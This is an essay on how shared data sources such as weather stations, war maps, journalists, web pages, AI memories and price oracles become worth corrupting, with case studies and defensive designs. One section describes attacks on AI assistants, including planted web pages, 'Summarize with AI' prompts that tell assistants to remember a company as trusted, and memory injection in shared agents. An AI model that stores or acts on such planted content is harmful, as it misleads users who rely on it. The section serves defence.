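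On 15 April the temperature reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply. No other station in the area recorded the spike, according to an analysis cited in NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026).

One trader had staked $119 that day, about 20 times their usual bet, that 18 °C would not be the day's high. Judging by the odds, other traders thought the chance of that was only about one in 180. The trader made a profit of $21,398 and later deleted the account.

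DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes another winner, an account less than a month old that turned $735 into nearly $14,000 on 6 April. None of these wins proves that the winner touched the sensor. Somebody watching the live readings could have seen the jump and bought the winning side before other traders noticed.

The evidence that somebody interfered with the station is stronger. Météo-France told DL News that it had complained to the airport police based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the data. It did not say what the findings were. The popular story that somebody used a hairdryer began as speculation on weather and betting forums, where others suggested a lighter. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly, said a portable heat source held near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough. That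 makes the story possible, but nobody has confirmed it.

The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to France's office for combating cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement by the French gambling regulator, ANJ. The investigation appears to be unfinished, and it is still not known who caused the jumps. On 16 July, ANJ ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, mainly because the site promoted illegal gambling. Polymarket went to court in August to contest the block, and users can still get around it, according to 24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026).

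The bet was easy to attack because it depended on the day's maximum, which a single brief reading can set. Heating the sensor by 5 °C for half an hour would raise the day's average by only about 0.1 °C. The false high was also unremarkable. The station's climate sheet, *Fiche climatologique* (2026), lists an average April high of 15.8 °C and a record of 28.6 °C. A signature from the sensor would not have exposed the false reading.

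The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, but false readings could also harm people who hadn't bet. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's data for take-offs and landings. Hallali's firm certifies weather data for insurance policies that pay out automatically under set conditions, which is why he was watching the station. These users had relied on it safely for years. By settling bets with the same readings, Polymarket gave strangers a reason to falsify them, and pilots and insurers bore part of the risk.

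On 19 April, Polymarket switched from the station at Charles de Gaulle to one at another airport, Paris-Le Bourget, but the bets still depended on a single station.

### Bribes and altered reports in the 1920s

People corrupted weather data for money long before prediction markets existed. Historian Jamie Pietruska recounts several cases in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026). In 1871 the *New York Times* reported that speculators betting on rain sometimes blocked the pipes. By the 1920s, gambling syndicates in large American cities were running lotteries on the official temperatures printed in newspapers. Gamblers offered weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record, and in St. Louis some altered the figures while messenger boys carried them to the newspapers.

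The Weather Bureau, the government's forecasting service, asked newspapers to reject any report with erasures on it. That helped protect the figures from tampering in transit, but not from a bribed official who wrote down the wrong number from the start. People in New Orleans discussed suspending publication of the figures for a month. The head of the bureau refused to withhold them because the public needed them, whether or not gamblers did.

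### The edited map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes a daily map of the fighting in Ukraine. In November 2025, Polymarket used it to settle a bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. Under the rules in Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 15* (2025), "Yes" would win if the map showed any part of one street intersection in red, even if Russia lost the intersection afterwards.

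Someone at ISW coloured the intersection red on the map, although there was no sign of a Russian advance there. The market resolved to "Yes", and the red was then removed. Some bettors stood to make up to 330 times their stake, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*.

In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" but didn't mention betting. The next day, ISW removed a researcher's name from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that ISW had fired him, but the institute didn't confirm this. There is no public proof that he made the edit for money or placed a bet.

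The time of the edit and the amount bet also remain unclear. ISW dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November, US Eastern time, while 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts it before 5:48 a.m. Eastern (10:48 UTC) on the 15th. Press reports say $1.3 million was bet, but a record of the market shows a volume of $289,000. The larger figure may include bets on the same town with other deadlines.

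An employee had changed the map through ISW's own systems, and the map came from the right website, so the defences against a stranger with a heat source would not have helped. Polymarket's rules excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map", which arguably covered the edit, but the market paid out before anybody established that it was an error.

ISW staff adjust the map throughout the day. They had built it for readers who could tolerate an error for a few hours, such as a general or a journalist who could check again in the morning. The bet treated this provisional map as final. ISW now posts a note on the map while edits are under way and another when the day's version is final. Polymarket changed its rules so that a capture counts only if it stays on the map through the next full daily update, according to Nasha Niva's *Institute for the Study of War Employee Edited Combat Map*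 (2025).

ISW told reporters that it "strenuously objects" to people settling bets with its maps. Polymarket's backup source for the Myrnohrad bet, the Ukrainian mapping project DeepState, had not agreed to this use of its map either. By mid-November 2025, almost $100 million was at stake in nearly 100 bets on the war, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). The publisher of a public map can't easily stop others from relying on it, but has to deal with the resulting threats to its accuracy.

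### The journalist who wouldn't change a report

On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh without injuring anyone. Polymarket users could bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and intercepted missiles didn't count. If the explosion came from the remains of an intercepted missile, "No" could win.

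Fabian (2026), in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, describes how the pressure on him grew. Strangers first sent polite emails asking for a correction. Somebody circulated a forged screenshot that seemed to show him accepting that the missile had been intercepted. A bettor offered another journalist part of the winnings for persuading Fabian to change the report. Finally, a man calling himself Haim threatened Fabian's life, described his family and said that the report would cost the bettors $900,000.

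Fabian went to the police and published the messages. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved. Fabian remained confident that a warhead had exploded, because of the size of the blast and because the Israeli military had told him so.

He had considered giving in. In The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), he recalls thinking the detail didn't really matter. He decided against it partly because the bettors would have made more demands once they knew pressure worked. He also said he wouldn't normally follow up on such a minor blast. Journalists, like mapmakers, check details in proportion to how much they expect them to matter, and the bet had attached high stakes to a trivial one.

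Much of that money arrived after he had published. The Washington Post calculated that about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and bettors put in another $7 million while the result was in dispute. A user who had checked the stakes that day would have badly underestimated the later pressure on Fabian. An old report can also become worth corrupting if the website can still edit it, so an agent that relies on an archived article should check whether the text has changed since publication.

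The attempt failed, which is some evidence that a person can be harder to corrupt than a thermometer. Fabian could see that strangers were suddenly interested in his work, ask himself why, and refuse. But his reliability depended on his courage, which nobody could have judged from his past articles. He worries that other journalists might accept a share of the winnings.

### Planting pages and memories for AI systems

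People who want to influence an AI system usually don't need to corrupt an established source, because they can create a new one. The journalist Thomas Germain describes doing this in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (BBC, February 2026). He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first, and cited a championship that didn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search results repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude didn't.

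One person did this, on a question nobody else had written about, so we can't infer a general success rate from it. The lack of competing pages made it easy, and a false page about a particular batch of insulin might have as little competition.

A dispute about Russian propaganda depends on the same point. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish more pro-Kremlin claims than most people would ever read, and some researchers suspect that the sites are meant mainly for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of answers.

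*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate. Of the chatbot answers it collected, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. Part of the gap is probably because NewsGuard included leading and deliberately malicious questions. The paper concluded that chatbots mostly cited these sites when better sources hadn't covered the subject. If so, publishing millions of pages is less effective than finding a question that few reliable sources answer.

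Controlled experiments, such as Wei and colleagues' tests with planted documents, can give higher rates because the researchers make sure the model sees the false text. A real attacker must first get that text into the search results.

Companies have also tried to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft's *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with the company's prewritten prompt, which includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. They counted attempts, so the figures don't show how often an assistant stored the instruction or later acted on it.

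The attack begins as a planted command, but its effect resembles corrupted data. If the medicine store's agent has a note in its memory that a supplier is reliable, it may prefer that supplier's recall notices months later, when no command is present. The user might never connect that preference with a button they clicked in the spring.

An attacker may not even need a website if several users share an agent's memory. In *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (2025), Dong, Xu and colleagues acted as ordinary users and asked the agent carefully worded questions that made it store misleading records of its own work. The agent stored these records more than 95% of the time on average, and they led it to the attacker's result for another user's question more than 70% of the time. Such tests use fairly small memories, and an agent should be less likely to retrieve a planted record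 when it competes with many genuine ones.

These attacks work for the same reason as the one at the airport. Some reviews and product comparisons have always been dishonest, but a false one used to influence only the people who read it. If thousands of agents now decide what to buy based on the same page, someone can profit by writing that page to sway them. An agent that judges a website by its record from before agents used it is relying on out-of-date evidence.

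### Comparing the cost of corruption with everyone's exposure

An operator can choose sources by asking whether corrupting one would cost more than all its users together could lose from a false answer:

*C > L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ*

*C* is the lowest cost of corrupting the source, including the risk of punishment. Each *L* is one user's potential loss. The test resembles the rule that a reporter's stake should exceed what they could gain by lying, but a weather station's operator can't ask for a larger bond when people start betting on its readings.

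The value at risk has to be added up across all users because one false reading can deceive all of them. Suppose 2,000 medicine stores each hold $50,000 of insulin and use the same agent, which destroys a batch whenever a certain web page lists it as contaminated. The page then controls $100 million of stock, and a competitor who wanted customers to switch brands might gladly spend $200,000 on faking it. An owner who considered only their own $50,000 of stock might think nobody would bother.

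The real cases fail the test by a wide margin:

| Source | What corruption required | Money bet on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airport thermometer | Probably a few minutes of physical access | About $1.4 million over two days |
| War map | One employee with permission to edit | $289,000 to $1.3 million |
| Journalist | A successful bribe or threat | At least $7 million |

The amounts in the table aren't the exact losses, because traders may buy and sell the same position several times. They also leave out harm to users who weren't betting, such as pilots.

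Users' losses are only a rough guide to an attacker's gain. A bettor can win at most what others lose, and usually wins less, so the test is cautious for bets. It can be too lenient when the attacker profits elsewhere, for example by selling replacement insulin or betting that the manufacturer's shares will fall, or when the attacker is a vandal who doesn't want a profit.

The cost is also hard to estimate. A heat source is cheap, but a person who carries one to an airport sensor risks prison, and that risk should count towards *C*. The risk deters someone who expects the police to find them more than it deters an anonymous trader abroad who pays somebody else to do it. In Paris, experts spotted the false readings quickly, but the trader still made money.

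Nobody has a complete list of who uses a public source, so an operator can't calculate the sum exactly. Some of it is easy to find, because prediction markets name their sources in their rules. The operator of the medicine store could search those rules every month for the weather stations and websites its agent uses. If a new bet appears, the agent should have to get independent confirmation before acting on that source, even if the source has never been wrong.

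The operator can also reduce the store's risk by using public weather readings only for low-stakes decisions, such as starting the compressor early on a warm afternoon. A bettor may still find the source worth corrupting, but the store would lose little as a result.

### Several stations, paid suppliers and hidden sources

Polymarket could have settled the Paris bets with the median reading from several stations. The other stations recorded no jump, so heating one sensor would have achieved nothing. With five stations, an attacker would have to heat three sensors at about the same time, which would take more equipment and more accomplices and bring more chances of being caught.

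The median, though, gives a typical temperature for the Paris area, which may suit a bettor but not a pilot who needs the temperature at the runway. The extra protection is also limited, because heating three sensors costs perhaps three or four times as much as heating one, while the money at stake can grow a hundredfold. And several maps of a war may all rely on the same video from the front, so checking more maps doesn't necessarily provide more independent evidence.

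A platform can instead pay a professional supplier. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co. on Markets*, reports that the betting exchange Kalshi announced an agreement on 27 August 2026 with The Weather Company, which runs weather.com and the Weather Channel app. On 14 August, Kalshi had begun using the company's data in place of the US National Weather Service's for some bets, including the one on New York's daily high.

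Unlike ISW, The Weather Company has agreed to this use of its data. It knows that money depends on its figures, so it can budget for security. Kalshi can also negotiate terms with it about errors and tampering. The company has a reputation to protect as well.

But The Weather Company, whose data settles the bets, benefits financially when people place more of them. It may earn a fee when readers follow its links, open a Kalshi account and trade, and it now shows Kalshi's odds in its app. This doesn't mean it would falsify a temperature, which would put a much larger business at risk. The National Weather Service had no such interest, and anyone can check its public records.

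A private supplier's staff may also see or correct a figure before customers do, so they have the same opportunity as the person who edited ISW's map. Gil suggests that weather bets are far less vulnerable to insider trading because people have so little control over the weather. The Paris case weakens that argument, since a bettor needs to control only the reading. Kalshi's climate and weather bets were on course for $1.1 billion in annual volume, or about $3 million a day, so an employee with early access could gain a lot.

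Another option is to hide which source will count. In the early twentieth century, a gambling syndicate in Albany based its lottery on temperatures from randomly chosen cities. If the organisers drew the cities late enough, a gambler wouldn't have known which official to bribe. A modern platform could publish a list of 20 stations and draw one after the day ends. An attacker who heated one sensor would have a one in 20 chance of affecting the result. For a prize of $21,398, the attacker's average gain would fall to about $1,070.

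The bet's outcome would depend partly on which station is drawn, making it less useful to a business that wants to insure against heat in one place. People would also have to trust the draw. If the platform keeps the list secret, customers can't check the result, and an employee who knows the list can sell it. A public draw after the readings are final avoids both problems, because customers can see the result and nobody knows it early enough to exploit it.

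Secrecy protects AI search less well. Search companies don't publish exactly how they rank pages, but anyone can put up a page, ask the assistant a question and see whether the answer changes. When some chatbots treated Germain's article as a possible joke, he updated it to insist that it wasn't satire, and they then seemed to take it more seriously. An attacker can easily repeat this until something works. The medicine store can make such experiments harder by keeping its agent's answers and choice of suppliers private, but an attacker who guesses which model the agent runs can practise on a copy.

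## Delays, plausibility limits and emergency stops

The only available source may be one that has become worth corrupting, so engineers also limit how much harm a false value can do before somebody notices it. They average readings over time, reject values that change too fast, refuse old data, switch to a backup source or stop the system. Each guard can itself cause losses if it blocks a true value or is badly configured.

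### Averaging a price over time

A time-weighted average price (TWAP) counts each price in proportion to how long it lasted. Suppose a token normally costs $0.10, and an attacker pushes the price to $10 for 12 seconds, which is the time between blocks on Ethereum. A lending contract that uses the average over the past 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, gets

*(1,788 × $0.10 + 12 × $10) / 1,800 = $0.166*

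The false price was a hundred times too high, but the average is only 66% too high.

The contract doesn't need to store every price to work this out. The exchange pool keeps a running total, to which it adds each price multiplied by the number of seconds it lasted. *ACon²* (2022), a proposal for combining price sources, gives the formula. If the total was *C₀* at time *t₀* and is *C₁* at time *t₁*, the average is

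*(C₁ − C₀) / (t₁ − t₀)*

In the example, the total grows by 298.8 over 1,800 seconds.

A geometric average multiplies prices instead of adding them, which reduces the effect of a spike much further:

*$0.10 × 100^(12/1,800) = $0.103*

The error is now about 3%.

Neither average helps much if the window is short. Over one minute, the same 12-second push would raise the arithmetic average to $2.08. *ACon²* names a short window as the main cause of a theft from the lending platform Inverse Finance. The theft involved a minor coin with no Chainlink feed.

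### What it costs to hold a false price

A push that lasts 12 seconds is too long for a flash loan, so the attacker needs other capital and risks losing it when other traders correct the price. Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, calculate that loss. In a pool that holds *y₀* dollars, multiplying the price by *r* costs

*y₀ × (√r + 1/√r − 2)*

For a pool with $100,000 and a hundredfold price increase, that is $810,000. This matches the earlier example, in which the trader paid $900,000 for 900,000 tokens worth $90,000 at the original price.

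Müller and colleagues also define the cost of keeping a price false over many blocks, but leave precise estimates to future work. The table gives a rough estimate of the cost of doubling the 30-minute average, from $0.10 to $0.20. It assumes that other traders fully restore the pool after every block, so the attacker has to pay for each push again.

| Time the attacker holds the false price | Arithmetic average: price needed and total cost | Geometric average: price needed and total cost |
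|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | $15.10, about $1.0 million | Impossibly high |
| 2 minutes | $1.60, about $2.3 million | $3,277, about $179 million |
| 15 minutes | $0.30, about $2.3 million | $0.40, about $3.8 million |
| 30 minutes | $0.20, about $1.8 million | $0.20, about $1.8 million |

The cost of pushing a price very high grows roughly with the square root of that price, whereas the arithmetic average rises in proportion to the price. A short, extreme spike is therefore the cheapest way to move an arithmetic average. With a geometric average, the cheapest way is to hold a modest false price for the full half hour, which gives other people more time to notice.

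These estimates hold only if somebody promptly trades against the attacker. Perhaps nobody will if the token is obscure, and an attacker who can sell the tokens back at the inflated price loses little more than fees. *ACon²* also warns that manipulators can lower the cost by colluding with block producers, who choose the order of transactions. A producer who assembles two blocks in a row can put the attacker's purchase at the end of the first and the sale at the start of the second. The false price then lasts 12 seconds before anyone can correct it.

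Using several pools makes manipulation more expensive if the oracle combines their prices well. Müller and colleagues show that a median weighted by the dollars in each pool forces an attacker to move prices in pools that hold at least half of those dollars. A weighted mean is harder to move by a small amount but can be easier to move by a large one. Once an attacker has tripled the price in a single pool, each further increase there gets cheaper.

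### When the price really has changed

An average responds just as slowly to a true change. If the token's price falls from $0.10 to $0.05 and stays there, half of the window still contains the old price 15 minutes later. The arithmetic average is then $0.075, and the geometric average is slightly closer to the new price, at $0.071.

A lender can lose money during this delay even if nobody manipulates the price. Suppose the price falls to $0.025 instead. After 15 minutes the arithmetic average is $0.0625, and a contract that lends 50% of the collateral's value pays out about $0.031 for a token that anyone can buy for $0.025. *Ormer* (2024), a proposal for a price oracle that resists manipulation, describes the same dilemma, in which short windows fail to filter out extreme prices and long windows leave errors that attackers can exploit.

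A median over time would ignore the 12-second spike. But if the price halved and stayed there, the median would remain at $0.10 for 15 minutes and then drop to $0.05 all at once. A median also takes more computation, and *Ormer* estimates that reading a price from a median-based oracle costs about three times as much in transaction fees as reading a TWAP.

### Polymarket's five-minute bets

Averaging suits some uses better than others. Polymarket offers bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall over periods as short as five minutes. It used to settle these bets on the price at a single moment, so a bettor could try to win by trading bitcoin on an exchange in the last few seconds.

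CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports an estimate that the manipulation moved about $1.28 million from ordinary traders to others. It also reports that 821 suspected manipulators made gross profits of $8.2 million. The unusual trading largely disappeared when the bets lasted 15 minutes instead of five, and the researchers also suggested settling bets on averaged prices.

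Polymarket adopted price averages on 7 August 2026, for seven cryptocurrencies according to *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* (Carter, 2026). Five-minute bets now use an average over 30 seconds, while 15-minute and four-hour bets use one over 60 seconds, according to the trading blogger casatrick in *"TWAP Fixes Latency" Is a Half-Truth That Will Cost Bot Traders Money*.

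A five-second push now moves the settlement price by only a sixth of the push's size. That may still be enough to change the winner of a close round. If the average would otherwise end $1 below bitcoin's starting price, a five-second push of just over $6 changes the result. But moving bitcoin's price even slightly takes money. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in the median betting round, people traded about 105,000 shares on Polymarket, worth at most $1 each, and $3.15 million of bitcoin on the exchange Binance.

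The delay does no harm here, because the bettors can agree to bet on the average. A lender can't rely on the average, because it needs to know what the collateral would sell for now.

### Change limits, staleness checks, fallbacks and pauses

A change limit rejects or trims a value that differs too much from the previous one. With a limit of 10% an hour, a feed that reads $0.10 can't report more than $0.11 an hour later, even if an attacker has pushed the price to $10. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) warns that such a limit can seriously distort a market when the real price moves further than the limit allows. Fixed minimum and maximum prices have the same drawback.

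A staleness check rejects a value that is older than a set limit. The right limit depends on how the feed works, because many feeds publish a new price only when the market has moved by a certain percentage or a certain time has passed. A lack of updates may therefore mean that the price is steady or that the reporters have stopped working. If a feed is supposed to update at least once an hour, a ten-minute limit would often reject good data, while a one-day limit could accept a price from before a crash.

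When a value fails these checks, the system can switch to a fallback source. Attackers may be able to exploit this by disabling a strong source to make the system rely on a weak one. A sensible operator restricts what the system may do while it uses the fallback, for example by allowing repayments but no new loans.

A pause stops some or all actions until somebody investigates. A lending platform that pauses everything prevents borrowers from repaying or adding collateral, so they may face liquidation as soon as it restarts. If it pauses only liquidations, borrowers are safe during the pause, but savers' losses grow if the collateral really is losing value.

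### Price floors for Luna and USDe

In May 2022 the cryptocurrency Luna lost nearly all its value within days. Chainlink's price feed for Luna had a minimum of $0.10, and it stopped following the market near that level. Venus, a lending platform, still valued Luna at about $0.107 when it was trading at around $0.01. Luna bought for $1,000 therefore counted as more than $10,000 of collateral. People bought Luna, deposited it and borrowed sound assets that they never repaid, which cost Venus about $11 million.

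The minimum would have been useful if a faulty reporter had sent a price of nearly zero, but in this case the price really was that low.

Binance had the opposite problem on 10 October 2025, during a general fall in cryptocurrency prices. The stablecoin USDe dropped to about $0.65 on Binance while it traded near $1 on other large markets. Binance valued collateral at the prices on its own market, so it liquidated the positions of customers whose USDe was worth much more elsewhere. It later paid about $283 million to compensate users affected by this and by similar falls in two other tokens.

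Binance then added a minimum price to its calculation for USDe, which should prevent a repeat of the October liquidations. But if USDe ever collapses as Luna did, the minimum will make worthless collateral look sound.

### A cap that fell below the true rate at Aave

In March 2026, a safeguard against inflated prices caused customers of Aave, a large lending platform, to lose money. Aave accepts as collateral a token called wstETH, which represents ether locked up to earn rewards. Each wstETH converts into a slowly growing amount of another token, stETH, so a sudden jump in the exchange rate probably means an attack. Aave therefore caps the rate it will accept. The cap starts from a reference rate on a reference date and grows at a fixed yearly pace.

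On 10 March an automated program updated the cap. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, by the risk management firm that ran the program, explains the error:

| | Intended | Recorded by the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rate | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Reference date | Seven days earlier | Seven days earlier |
| Resulting cap | Above the true rate | About 1.1939, below the true rate |

Another guard in the contract had prevented the reference rate from updating fully. It limited increases to 3% every three days, but the old reference of 1.1572 needed to rise by 6.1%. The reference date had no such limit, so the contract calculated the cap using the right number of days but a starting rate that was too low. As a result, Aave valued wstETH about 2.85% below its true rate.

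That small error triggered about $26 million in liquidations across 34 accounts because some customers had borrowed almost as much as the rules allowed. Roughly 499 ether went to liquidators and fees, and Aave recovered about 141 of it through refunds. It planned to compensate the borrowers with the recovered ether and funds from its treasury.

In a follow-up, Chaos Labs wrote that nobody had updated the reference rate for over a year. In a normal week the rate changes by less than 0.1%, so the 3% limit would never have mattered. The *Post-Mortem* by LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, points out that this was the new program's first update, and that a simulation, or just a comparison of the new cap with the current rate, would have revealed the mistake. LlamaRisk was asking for the right to co-sign such updates, so it had an interest in stricter checks, but the comparison is simple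 and would clearly have worked.

Chaos Labs attributes the loss to a configuration error and says the cap's design was sound. I think the design was partly at fault, because the contract accepted a rate and a date that didn't match.

One suggestion in the discussion was to pause liquidations whenever the rate fell strangely. Chaos Labs replied that this could defeat the cap, which sometimes has to be below the reported rate to reject a manipulated one. Aave could avoid this problem by using the capped rate for new loans and the reported rate for liquidations. An attacker who inflated the rate still couldn't borrow more, and existing borrowers wouldn't lose their collateral because of a faulty cap. However, an inflated rate would delay liquidations that were really needed.

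### Moonwell's wrong prices and its five-day wait

Moonwell, another lending platform, accepted a price that even a rough plausibility limit would have rejected. In November 2025 its oracle valued one token, wrsETH, at about 1.65 million ether, or $5.8 billion. An attacker began borrowing against the token within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*.

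Three months later, Moonwell made an error in the other direction. A token called cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or $2,200. On 15 February 2026 the platform switched to a new price calculation that did not multiply by the dollar price of ether, so it valued cbETH at $1.12. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that liquidators could then repay about a dollar of debt and receive a token worth $2,200. They took 1,096 tokens. Human reviewers and an AI review tool had missed the error, and token holders had approved the change with 99.1% of the votes cast.

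The platform's risk manager noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the amount of cbETH that people could borrow to almost nothing. But the liquidations continued because correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days. Platforms impose such waits so that users can inspect a change before it takes effect and withdraw their money if they dislike it, but in this case the wait kept a known error in place.

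The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell sets out $2.68M cbETH liquidation compensation framework* (2026) reports that about 181 borrowers suffered net losses totaling $2.68 million. Rekt separately reports $1.78 million in loans that nobody will repay.

Moonwell could have let its risk manager pause liquidations immediately while keeping the slow procedure for setting prices. The power to pause is less dangerous to hand out than the power to set a price, because someone who stole the manager's key could stop the platform for a while but couldn't use a false price to take anyone's collateral.

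### Surprising data can be true

A rule that rejected any fall of more than 90% in a day would have protected Moonwell's borrowers, but it would also have hidden Luna's collapse from the people lending against it. A filter based only on how surprising a value is can't distinguish a broken feed from a real disaster. Real surprises are often the most important data because somebody has to act on them.

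A filter that discards implausible readings can be right most of the time and still be a bad choice. Suppose that over several years a medicine store gets eleven alarming temperature readings, ten from faulty thermometers and one from a real cooling failure. Software that discards all eleven is right ten times, but the store loses $50,000 of insulin in the real failure. Checking every reading, at $200 per inspection, would cost $2,200. The store should therefore check implausible readings instead of discarding them.

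### How fast a cold room can warm

A full cold room can't warm up quickly, because its contents absorb a lot of heat. This gives the store one advantage over a lending contract, since a token can lose 99% of its value in a day.

Suppose the room holds 500 kg of stock that takes about as much heat to warm as water does, and 2 kilowatts of heat leak in when the compressor stops. Warming 500 kg of water by 1 °C takes about 2.1 million joules, so the stock warms by

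*2,000 / 2,100,000 ≈ 0.00095 °C per second*,

or about 3.4 °C an hour. Warming it by 20 °C in one minute would take 700 kilowatts, which no fault in a refrigerator could supply. Unless the building is on fire, a reading that jumps by 20 °C in a minute points to the sensor. It may have broken, or somebody may have warmed it or taken it out of the room.

The limit on how fast readings may change depends on where the probe is. Air warms much faster than the vials, so the reading from a bare probe near the door may jump by several degrees when somebody opens the door on a hot day, although the vials are still cold. The store can put the probe in a small bottle of glycol so that it warms about as slowly as a vial. The readings then match the temperature of the vials more closely, and a strict limit will reject fewer true readings.

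A patient attacker can stay within the limit by raising the false reading by 3 °C over an hour. A thermometer stuck at 4 °C will also pass, and fresh timestamps on its readings won't reveal the fault. The software can catch some stuck thermometers by looking for readings that never vary, since a working compressor switches on and off, making the temperature rise and fall slightly.

The slow warming also gives the agent time to check. If the stock starts at 5 °C and the compressor fails, the stock takes about 50 minutes to reach the 8 °C maximum. The agent shouldn't rely on a long average, because when the temperature rises steadily, a 30-minute average lags 15 minutes behind it, which would use up more than a quarter of the time available.

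### Matching the evidence to the action

How sure the agent needs to be depends on whether somebody can undo what it does. Suppose it costs $200 to move the stock to another refrigerator and $50,000 to lose it. If *p* is the probability that the cooling has failed, moving the stock is worthwhile when

*p × $50,000 > $200*,

which means any probability above 0.4%. The agent can reasonably move the stock because of a reading that is probably false.

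Destroying the stock requires far more evidence. Once a suspect batch is locked away, it can't harm a patient, and keeping it another day might cost $100. Destroying it immediately saves that $100 but wastes $50,000 if the batch is sound. The agent would have to be more than 99.8% sure the batch is bad to justify destroying it immediately, so it should wait for a second check that doesn't depend on the same thermometer or notice.

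| Decision | Can somebody undo it? | What to do while the data are in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the cooling | Only if the stock hasn't frozen | Keep cooling at the last setting that worked |
| Move the stock | Yes | Move it, if the other refrigerator is cold |
| Lock away a suspect batch | Yes, if patients have another supply | Lock it away |
| Destroy a batch | No | Wait for a second check and the pharmacist's approval |
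| Sign a year's electricity contract | Usually not | Keep paying the market price |

The table's entry for cooling shows that a command can do permanent damage even if the agent can reverse it. The agent can turn the compressor down at any time, but frozen insulin is ruined. If a thermometer falsely reads 12 °C, the agent could destroy the whole stock by responding in a way that looks routine. The owner can prevent this by limiting how long the agent may run the compressor at full power based on one reading.

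Attackers can also abuse actions that are easy to undo. Fifty false alarms would cost the store $10,000 in moves, and the staff might start to ignore the alarms. A thief might want the agent to move the stock to a room with a weaker lock. The agent should have a daily limit on moves and call the pharmacist when it reaches that limit.

The software around the model should enforce these rules, because prompts that asked agents to verify their data helped only modestly in experiments. The program that releases a batch for destruction should not do so until it has received the second check, whatever the model has concluded. As with a challenge window, the wait is useful only if somebody checks something during it.

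No single default response to doubtful readings is safe for every task. A warehouse robot can usually stop when its sensors disagree, but a drone that cuts its motors will fall. A lending platform can refuse new loans for an hour with little harm. If the store's agent switched everything off, the stock would be too warm within the hour, and an attacker who couldn't get the agent to destroy the insulin could spoil it by triggering the stop. The owner should choose a default for each device in advance and test it by unplugging a thermometer.

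## When the overseer relies on the same feed as the agent

Many of the safeguards so far rely on a person or program to check what the agent is about to do. That checker often gets its information from the same place as the agent. A theft in April 2026 shows what can go wrong, although it involved no AI. A program that was supposed to observe another blockchain received false answers, while the tools that monitored it received true ones.

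### How the KelpDAO theft worked

KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether locked up to earn rewards. The original tokens are on Ethereum, and copies circulate on other blockchains. When someone moves rsETH to Unichain, for example, a contract on Ethereum locks the originals and a contract on Unichain creates the same number of copies. To move the tokens back, the owner destroys the copies, Unichain sends a message, and the contract on Ethereum releases the originals.

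The contract on Ethereum can't read Unichain directly, so it needs an oracle, even though the outside data is on another ledger. KelpDAO used LayerZero, a messaging system in which verifiers check the sending chain and sign the messages they find there. The verifiers also read the chain indirectly, by querying servers that keep a copy of it.

LayerZero (2026) describes how an attacker tricked one of the company's developers in March and used the stolen access to alter two of these servers. Security firms attribute the attack to North Korea. The altered servers sent false data to LayerZero's verifier but correct data to its monitoring tools. On 18 April, about an hour before the theft, the attacker sent a flood of traffic to the outside servers that the verifier also used. They stopped responding, and the verifier fell back on the two altered ones.

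Those servers falsely reported that someone had destroyed 116,500 rsETH on Unichain. The verifier signed the message with its genuine keys. KelpDAO's contract required no other signature, so it released tokens worth about $292 million to the attacker.

| Observer | What it relied on | What it saw |
|---|---|---|
| LayerZero's verifier | The two altered servers | A message from Unichain moving 116,500 rsETH |
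| LayerZero's monitoring tools | Answers that the altered servers left true | No such message |
| KelpDAO's contract | The verifier's signature | A valid attestation |
| Anyone reading Unichain through another server | An honest copy of the chain | No such message |

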